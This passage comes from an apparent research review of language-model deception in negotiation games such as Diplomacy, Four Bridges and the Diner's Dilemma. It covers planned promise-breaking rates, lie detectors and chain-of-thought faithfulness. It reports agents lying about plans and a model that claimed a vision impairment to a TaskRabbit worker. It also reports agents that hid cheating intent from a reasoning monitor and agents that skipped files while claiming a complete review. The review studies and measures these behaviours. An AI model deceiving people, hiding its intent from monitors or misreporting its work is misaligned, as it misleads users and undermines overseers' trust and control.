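4. The agents see the results and rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They see their own ratings again when planning the next round.

In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 3 points. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. If all five order it, each gets 2. An agent can profit by announcing "cheap" and ordering "expensive", as long as the others don't do the same.

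Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement:

premeditation rate = breaches in which plan and announcement differed / all breaches

The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The table covers groups in which all five agents ran the same model. It shows the share of announcements that the agents broke, with the premeditation rate in brackets. The premeditation rate is calculated from the published breakdown.

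| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (split a bill) | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar (go only if few others do) | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons (fish without emptying the lake) | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (one player must bear a cost) | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
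| Public Goods (pay into a shared pool) | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

In the three cases where agents broke nearly every announcement, almost all the breaches were already in the plan, compared with 79 per cent over the whole table. Claude's share of broken announcements ranged from 0 to 62 per cent, GPT's from 15 to 97 and Llama's from 10 to 99, so none of the three has a single rate of dishonesty. Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranged from 0 to 98.6 per cent, but the lower figure is Claude's and the higher is Llama's.

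An agent can plan a falsehood without trying to exploit anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This gave them an average of 2.99 points, almost the best result the group could share. A Diplomacy player who threatens an attack without intending one makes a similar false statement. The Claude agents all announced "cheap" and ordered "expensive" in the first round, but in the second only 6 per cent ordered something other than what they had announced. Their scores hardly changed, because most still ordered the expensive dish but now announced it.

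Some of the categories are hard to interpret without knowing an agent's plan just after its announcement. Shi and colleagues call a breach "impulsive" when the plan and announcement matched. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent may sincerely offer to volunteer, then change its mind because it reads that someone else will do it. They also class an agent as intending to deceive if its plan and announcement differ, even if it then does what it announced. This describes 22 per cent of Claude's turns in the El Farol Bar game. Since the agents announce in sequence, on some of those turns Claude may have read that the bar was filling up, decided to stay at home, and honestly said so.

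The instructions may raise the premeditation rate. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which could lead it to plan a mismatch. The agent then sees that plan again before it announces and before it acts, so it may carry out the mismatch simply by following its own notes.

It is also unclear how often the lies worked. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round when it announced first, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while Claude treated them as non-binding. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish when every other player announced the expensive one, so Llama may have ordered it out of habit, regardless of the announcements.

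The rates differ too much among these six small games to predict the rate in Diplomacy, where players negotiate in private, order many units at once and make promises that last for game years. The method can still be used there, though comparing a vague promise with a long list of orders takes extra work. Duffy and colleagues built a private summary into their Diplomacy harness, but the model writes it after the talks. Adding a planning step before the first message would let researchers apply the test to every promise about the current turn.

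The game So Long Sucker is closer to Diplomacy, because a player has to betray an ally to win. In January 2026, a researcher had four language models play 162 games of it and found 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public messages. One model privately planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they should work together. Another, GPT-OSS 120B, recorded no private thoughts in 146 games, so its messages could not be checked this way.

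### Looking for a motive in the offer

Without a record of the plan, a researcher can still ask whether lying would have benefited the player. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper with a detector called CTRL-D, which uses the bait, switch and edge values described earlier.

This example uses invented numbers, each a share of the final score, to show how the detector assesses Germany's offer. If Germany keeps its word, France expects 0.17 from following the proposal and 0.14 from its own plan, so the bait is 0.03. If France follows the proposal and Germany attacks, France expects 0.10, so the switch, its loss from trusting a false promise, is 0.07. Germany expects 0.19 from attacking Burgundy if it is exposed and 0.15 if it is defended, so the edge is 0.04. A small neural network then combines the bait, switch, and edge with a numerical representation of the message's wording.

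They trained the network on about 1,800 messages from games in which the senders had labelled their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages, including 80 lies, and compared it with three methods that lacked the three values.

| Method | Flags that were lies (precision) | Lies it flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
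| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised moves with CICERO's forecast | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Text classifier from the study that collected the labels | 26.3% | 17.1% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, but it missed 61 other lies. The language model had higher recall, which Wongkamjan and colleagues had said they wanted to maximise, but it also flagged 412 truthful messages. The model often treated a departure from CICERO's forecast as a sign of lying, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves.

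Because CTRL-D produced only 20 flags, its true precision could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. In a larger collection of Diplomacy games from Meta, people who checked its flags agreed with 73 per cent of them. They compared the promises with the final orders, so they could confirm that a sender broke a promise but not that the sender had planned to.

The detector had nothing to calculate for 41 of the 61 lies it missed, because the program that turns messages into moves found no proposed move in them. All 41 were lies about something other than moves. When the researchers corrected the moves by hand for the other 20, recall rose to 30 per cent.

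CTRL-D's one false alarm in the test shows the limits of this approach. Germany suggested that Russia make a certain move and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. The detector had identified a motive for betrayal, and it had no record of Germany's plan to show whether Germany intended to act on it. Its scores are useful for deciding which promises to investigate, because a large switch and edge give the speaker a motive to lie, but an honest ally can have the same motive.

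### What each kind of record can prove

For promises about the current turn, CICERO's logged intents are the strongest evidence available for any of these players, because CICERO submitted its latest plan as its orders. The logs could show whether its disputed promise about the North Sea was false, but not why CICERO made it.

Among human players, the speaker's own labels come closest to recording intent. If a player labels a message when sending it, later events can't influence the label, but it still depends on the player being honest with the researchers and on how the study defines a lie. Researchers could also ask a language model to label its messages, but the labels would be more text from the same model, and the request might make the model more careful about what it promises.

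When GPT-4o compared France's promises with its orders in the Diplomacy benchmark, it could at best establish that France broke a promise, not that it had planned to. A judge can learn more about the speaker's plan if it also reads the speaker's reasoning. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored each from 1 (no mention of the promise) to 5 (strategic thinking, such as noticing that nobody could observe the choice). Most models scored mainly at the low end, and the study concludes that they usually broke promises without reflecting on it.

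That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the high premeditation rates in *When Agents Lie*, which shares several authors and uses the same six games. Unlike that paper, however, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* assigned the announcements, so the models never decided to make a false one. The prompt also asked only for "brief reasoning" along with the action, so reasoning that doesn't mention the supposed promise is weak evidence about whether the model ignored it or took it into account.

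### Do private notes reflect what drives the move?

Private notes are the most informative record for language models because they can contain both a plan and its purpose. The serious objection is that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with what determines its action. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint, and other work in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic of the internal workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the model invented a plausible chain of reasoning for an answer that the prompt had supplied.

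If the same thing happens in Diplomacy, Germany's note about leaving Burgundy exposed could have been made up to sound like a scheming player and have had no influence on Germany's orders. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call what they measured self-reported premeditation.

One reply is that the plans still predict the moves. In the same-model groups that Shi and colleagues tested, agents broke their announcements about 90 per cent of the time when their private plan contradicted the announcement, and about 17 per cent of the time when it matched. Part of that gap comes from combining very different games, but breaches were more common when the plan contradicted the announcement in 16 of the 17 pairings of model and game that had any such plans.

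The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where agents whose plan contradicted their announcement broke the announcement 7 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the rest. Many of the agents with a contradictory plan had perhaps changed it after reading other announcements and then honestly announced the new one, in which case the old plan would be a misleading guide to what they did.

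*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. In AI Diplomacy, a model that forms a plan during the talks needs its notes to carry that plan over to the orders, unless the messages reveal it. This supports reading the notes as plans, but the reasons they give may still be wrong. If Germany notes that it will attack Burgundy "because France is about to betray me," the plan can be accurate even if the reason is made up.

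Researchers can test the plan and the reason separately by replaying a saved position. To test the plan, they could change "attack Burgundy" to "support France into Belgium" in Germany's diary and ask for its orders 30 times. If Germany still attacks as often as before, the diary wasn't driving the move. To test the reason, they could change the factor that the model called decisive, as *Position* (2026) describes. If Germany wrote that it would attack because Burgundy had no support, they could add a French order supporting Burgundy to the forecast that Germany reads. If Germany attacks anyway, that would cast doubt on the stated reason, but not on the plan.

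A hostile plan in a model's notes is stronger evidence of a planned lie than a friendly plan is of sincerity, because a model can leave its real intention out. Training can make such omissions more likely. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes an experiment in which a second model monitored the reasoning of agents that cheated on their tasks. Under too much training pressure, the agents kept cheating and learned to hide their intent. If developers penalised Diplomacy models for writing down planned betrayals, the models might record fewer of them but betray other players just as often.

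## Does lying in a game that allows it say anything about honesty elsewhere?

Lying in Diplomacy shows that a model can deceive and will do so under some conditions, but nobody has yet shown that such lying predicts dishonesty in ordinary use. Some people see the lies as legitimate play that shows only skill. Park and colleagues think CICERO matters because Meta tried to make it honest and failed. The AI Diplomacy team thinks the games reveal differences between models that should affect which one a person picks for a job.

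### What the players agreed to

The rules of Diplomacy let players say anything, and everyone who joins a game knows this. A player who loses Burgundy to a false promise has no more reason to complain than a poker player who folds to a bluff. On this view, lying well in Diplomacy is evidence of a program's skill at the game, not of its character.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar doubt about language models in general. Most present themselves as helpful and honest by default, so researchers who want to study deception often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. This makes it unclear whether the model is trying to make anyone believe something false or is following what it takes to be an instruction to play a deceptive character. The same doubt applies when a prompt tells a model to pursue world domination in a game known for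 treachery.

Consent determines whether a lie wrongs the person who hears it, but a lie can show something about the liar with or without consent. o3's note about having misled Germany is evidence that o3 can keep track of a victim's false belief and plan around it. Consent does weaken the inference from "it lied to Germany" to "it would lie to me". Plenty of people bluff at cards and never cheat a customer, so that inference needs evidence from situations where nobody has agreed to be lied to.

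The players in CICERO's league had also given only partial consent. They had accepted that opponents might lie about moves and alliances, but nobody told them that one opponent was a machine. This would have mattered to them, since Lee reports that people lied more to CICERO once they recognised it as an AI. Still, a player who accepts false promises as part of the game presumably accepts them from any opponent. The players hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment against a machine, but that doesn't make an ordinary betrayal in the game wrong.

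CICERO's excuse about its girlfriend is harder to defend, even if "anything" in the rules could be read to include lies about being human. The players' agreement to allow lying depends on knowing who is playing, so a person who secretly controlled two of the seven countries couldn't justify it by pointing out that players may lie. Park and colleagues recommend "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to make AI systems clearly distinguishable from people.

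Their survey includes a similar lie from outside any game. GPT-4 needed a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out. According to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), the worker jokingly asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. Unlike a Diplomacy player, the worker had not agreed to a game that allows lying. But the two lies came from unrelated systems, so they don't show that a habit of lying spreads from games to other work.

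### Meta's attempt at honesty

The argument from consent doesn't rebut Park and colleagues' criticism, because Meta set out to build an honest player. If that player deceives people, it is no defence that the rules allow lying. In Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, a 2024 news release, Park says Meta trained its AI to win but "failed to train its AI to win honestly". Park also told AFP that people can dismiss such cases only if they expect AI's deceptive capabilities to stay at about their current level.

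Whether CICERO's behavior tells us about agents outside Diplomacy depends on what caused it. CICERO had no rule that made it keep its word, and designers could easily repeat that mistake in other agents. For example, an agent that arranges deliveries and replans after every email could send only messages that match its plan at the time and still repeatedly break its agreements.

CICERO's failure is much weaker evidence about whether developers can train a present-day chatbot to be honest, because Meta relied on planned moves and filters to control what CICERO wrote. Park's broader explanation in the news release is that AI systems deceive because deception turned out to be the best way to do well at their training task. This fits CICERO poorly, because its training never rewarded a successful lie.

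### Peace under a different scoring rule

If deception in Diplomacy is only a response to the game's incentives, then different incentives should produce different behaviour. *Welfare Diplomacy* tested part of this in 2023 by changing how players score. After each Winter, every power receives

points = supply centres held − units on the board

The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner. A power with six centres and six units earns nothing. If it disbands four units, it earns four points a year, but the remaining two may not be enough to defend six centres. Unlike in standard Diplomacy, where one player's gain is always a loss for the others, all seven players can do well as long as they trust each other enough to disarm.

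The team ran ten-year games in which copies of the same model played each other. Most models reduced their armies over time. GPT-4 and Claude 2, both leading models in 2023, achieved higher joint welfare than players who moved at random, but many others did no better than random play. On average, the models captured far fewer centres from each other than under the standard rules.

They were also easy to exploit. The team built an exploiter that behaved like GPT-4 until the other players were down to ten units or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for Diplomacy without messages and seized their undefended centres. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed again and collected its points. A single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense. Its victims, whom the team called "extremely dovish and credulous", kept attributing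 peaceful motives to it long after it had started attacking.

These results are dated and come from five games per condition. They also measure captured centres, a poor guide to honesty because a player with nothing to gain from lying may keep the peace without being honest. Still, they suggest that much of the aggression in standard Diplomacy comes from the scoring.

If a model lies in Diplomacy simply because the scoring rewards it, it may also lie in any job where deception is rewarded. An agent negotiating for a client, for example, has a similar incentive if lying would earn the client more money. *Welfare Diplomacy* expresses uncertainty about how well findings from the game transfer to real settings.

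### The same incentives, different models

The company Every argued in August 2025 that games reveal traits that help people choose a model for a given task. DeepMind's 2022 study of contracts, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, treats Diplomacy as an abstract version of real-world negotiation. If models behave very differently with the same instructions, payoffs and opponents, incentives alone can't explain their behavior. The promise-breaking rates from the Diplomacy benchmark are only weak evidence of such differences.

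A simpler game provides better evidence. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (November 2026) had four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the other three don't know that anyone does. The agents exchange messages for 35 seconds and then start choosing rooms.

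The informed agent's prompt describes its knowledge as secret and asks it to maximise its score, but no instruction tells it to deceive. Eight models each took this role in 49 games against the same mix of opponents. By Casey and colleagues' measure, the models deceived their opponents in 73 per cent of games. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as Terra, deceived in 90 per cent.

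Deception gained the models little. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91 per cent of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive play. The large gaps between models therefore look like differences in what they tend to do when nobody tells them how to behave.

Under their broad measure, however, an agent counts as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses that knowledge to help the others. Grok mostly kept quiet or endorsed a plan that put someone else in the death room. Opus 5 and Fable 5 usually went further and proposed the death room to another agent. Yet the team classified only one of the 392 games as involving a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. By the definitions used earlier, the models withheld information and steered others into danger but almost never told an outright lie.

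Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90 per cent to zero for Sol and from 100 to 18 per cent for Opus 5, but stayed high for Fable 5 and Grok. But the number of games with an outright false statement rose from 1 to 42. Grok accounted for 28 of these, and in nearly all 42 the informed agent denied knowing the location when asked.

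Opus 5 and Fable 5 had looked equally deceptive, but they behaved differently once one sentence was added. A single honesty score would hide this difference, which would matter to someone choosing a negotiator because the other side often asks direct questions.

A client also wouldn't want an agent that discloses everything. Sol and Terra revealed the death room in every game once the others knew that someone had the information. An equally open sales agent would tell each buyer the lowest price its client would accept. A good human negotiator declines to answer. That is neither a lie nor a disclosure, but Casey and colleagues' definition would count it as deception.

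The objection that it is only a game applies here too. When the team told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Opus 5's figure changed much, falling from 100 to 76 per cent. The other models may have given little weight to harming someone, or they may have understood that "death" in a game built on Minecraft meant losing a point. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously in a game than in real use.

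### Does honesty carry over?

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, tested twelve models on MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures a model to contradict something it has shown it believes. They compared the results with how often each model won as an "imposter" in a Minecraft version of Among Us, where imposters secretly kill the other players and talk their way out of suspicion.

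The more honest models won slightly less often, but the correlation was only −0.16, which chance could easily produce. Honesty in the two settings could still be related, because a study of twelve models has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.7 or stronger.

Win rates are also a poor measure of willingness to lie. The game assigns imposters to deceive, and physical tactics such as killing out of sight mattered more for winning than talk did. GPT-5-mini's win rate as an imposter fell from 58 to 21 per cent when it used more reasoning, because it kept waiting for a moment without witnesses. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* uses an example from MASK to argue that a model may only be playing a part. If so, Ahn and colleagues compared role-play in the game with role-play in MASK.

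Casey and colleagues found clearer signs of a connection by working in the other direction, from honesty methods developed elsewhere to behaviour in their game. They gave the informed role to Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. It deceived the others in 86 per cent of games. The team then tried two ways of making it more honest:

- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers. At the highest strength, deception fell to zero.
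- Adversarial honesty training adjusts the model towards honest answers while disturbing its inputs to make the task harder. Deception fell to 6 per cent.

Researchers had developed both methods on scenarios in which a model reports about itself, not on this game. So honesty in the game and honesty elsewhere seem to depend partly on the same internal mechanisms, at least in this model. The result is also evidence against Park's 2024 remark to AFP that our ability to train for honesty was "very low".

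But Qwen did worse in the game when it was more honest. It had a food room to itself in 80 per cent of games before the changes, 27 per cent with the strongest steering and 37 per cent after the honesty training. The other agents believed its warnings more often, and they ran faster, so they could take a safe room before Qwen did. The experiment also doesn't show that an unmodified model that lies in a game will lie at work, because strong steering or training towards honesty could change its behaviour in both settings even if it normally treats them differently.

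### Training a model on Diplomacy

Good Start Labs, a company that grew out of AI Diplomacy, trained a large Qwen model on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that the model improved by more than 10 per cent on other games, including the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It also did better on Tau2, a customer support benchmark, and AssetOpsBench, an industrial maintenance benchmark. Duffy attributes these gains to Diplomacy teaching a model to track context, shift priorities and communicate strategically.

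Duffy is the company's chief executive and has an interest in this result. According to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), the company generates training data from games for leading AI developers, and Every, which published Duffy's article, is one of its investors. In the same announcement, Every called the lying and betrayal in AI Diplomacy an ideal source of training data on alignment and deception. The reported gains may well be real, and they suggest that some skills transfer from Diplomacy. But none of the four tests measures honesty, and both honest and dishonest negotiators can use strategic communication.

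A model that the company has released shows what such training can reward. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes a version of Qwen3-235B that learned by playing France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast. The description doesn't identify it as the model in Duffy's article. In each phase, its main reward was

centres gained + 0.2 × (centres held − 3)

It also received 0.02 for every message it sent in a movement phase, true or false. Suppose France promises Italy peace and then takes Venice. The capture earns 1 point immediately and another 0.2 in each phase that France holds the city. France loses nothing by breaking the promise unless Italy, or another player who no longer trusts France, takes centres back. Each training game lasted only ten phases, a few game years, which left little time for retaliation. Successful lies would therefore have benefited the agent, much as they did DeepMind's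 agents when retaliation was weak.

Nobody has reported whether this model became less honest. The average number of supply centres it held rose from 3.9 to 4.9 over the first 25 of 240 planned updates, but better tactics alone could explain that.

Narrow training can make a model behave badly in other settings, which is some reason for concern. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that models became less honest on unrelated tests when as little as 1 per cent of their training examples were misaligned. However, those examples didn't come from games, and a model trained on Diplomacy might learn that lying is normal only in Diplomacy, as most human players do.

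### What a proper comparison would need

There appears to be no published study that compares how well a set of models keep promises in Diplomacy with how honest they are in ordinary use. Such a study would put the same models through three kinds of task:

1. Full-press Diplomacy, with a record of each model's plans before and after every promise.
2. A negotiation for a client with similar opportunities to profit from a broken promise, but with no mention of a game.
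3. Everyday work in which a researcher can check the model's claims. Casey and colleagues cite an experiment by Smyth and colleagues in which agents asked to review a set of files skipped some of them in most runs, and usually hid this or claimed a complete review.

If models lied in Diplomacy but not when working for a client, that would support the view that game lies are only play. If the models that lied most in Diplomacy also lied most for clients and about their own work, the games would be useful for choosing an agent. Testing about 30 models would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 between lying in the game and lying elsewhere.

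To test whether training on Diplomacy makes a model less honest in other work, researchers could train one copy of the model on full-press Diplomacy, a second on the same game with a penalty for planned lies, and a third on Diplomacy without messages. They would then test the three copies and the original model on the same everyday work. The third copy would help them estimate how much of any change came from learning to win rather than from learning to lie.

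Researchers could run a first check without any new training, because Good Start Labs has published its Diplomacy-trained adapter, a set of changes that anyone can apply to the original Qwen model. They could run the same honesty tests on the model with and without the adapter. A drop in honesty after only 25 updates would be alarming. If the results didn't change, longer training might still have an effect.
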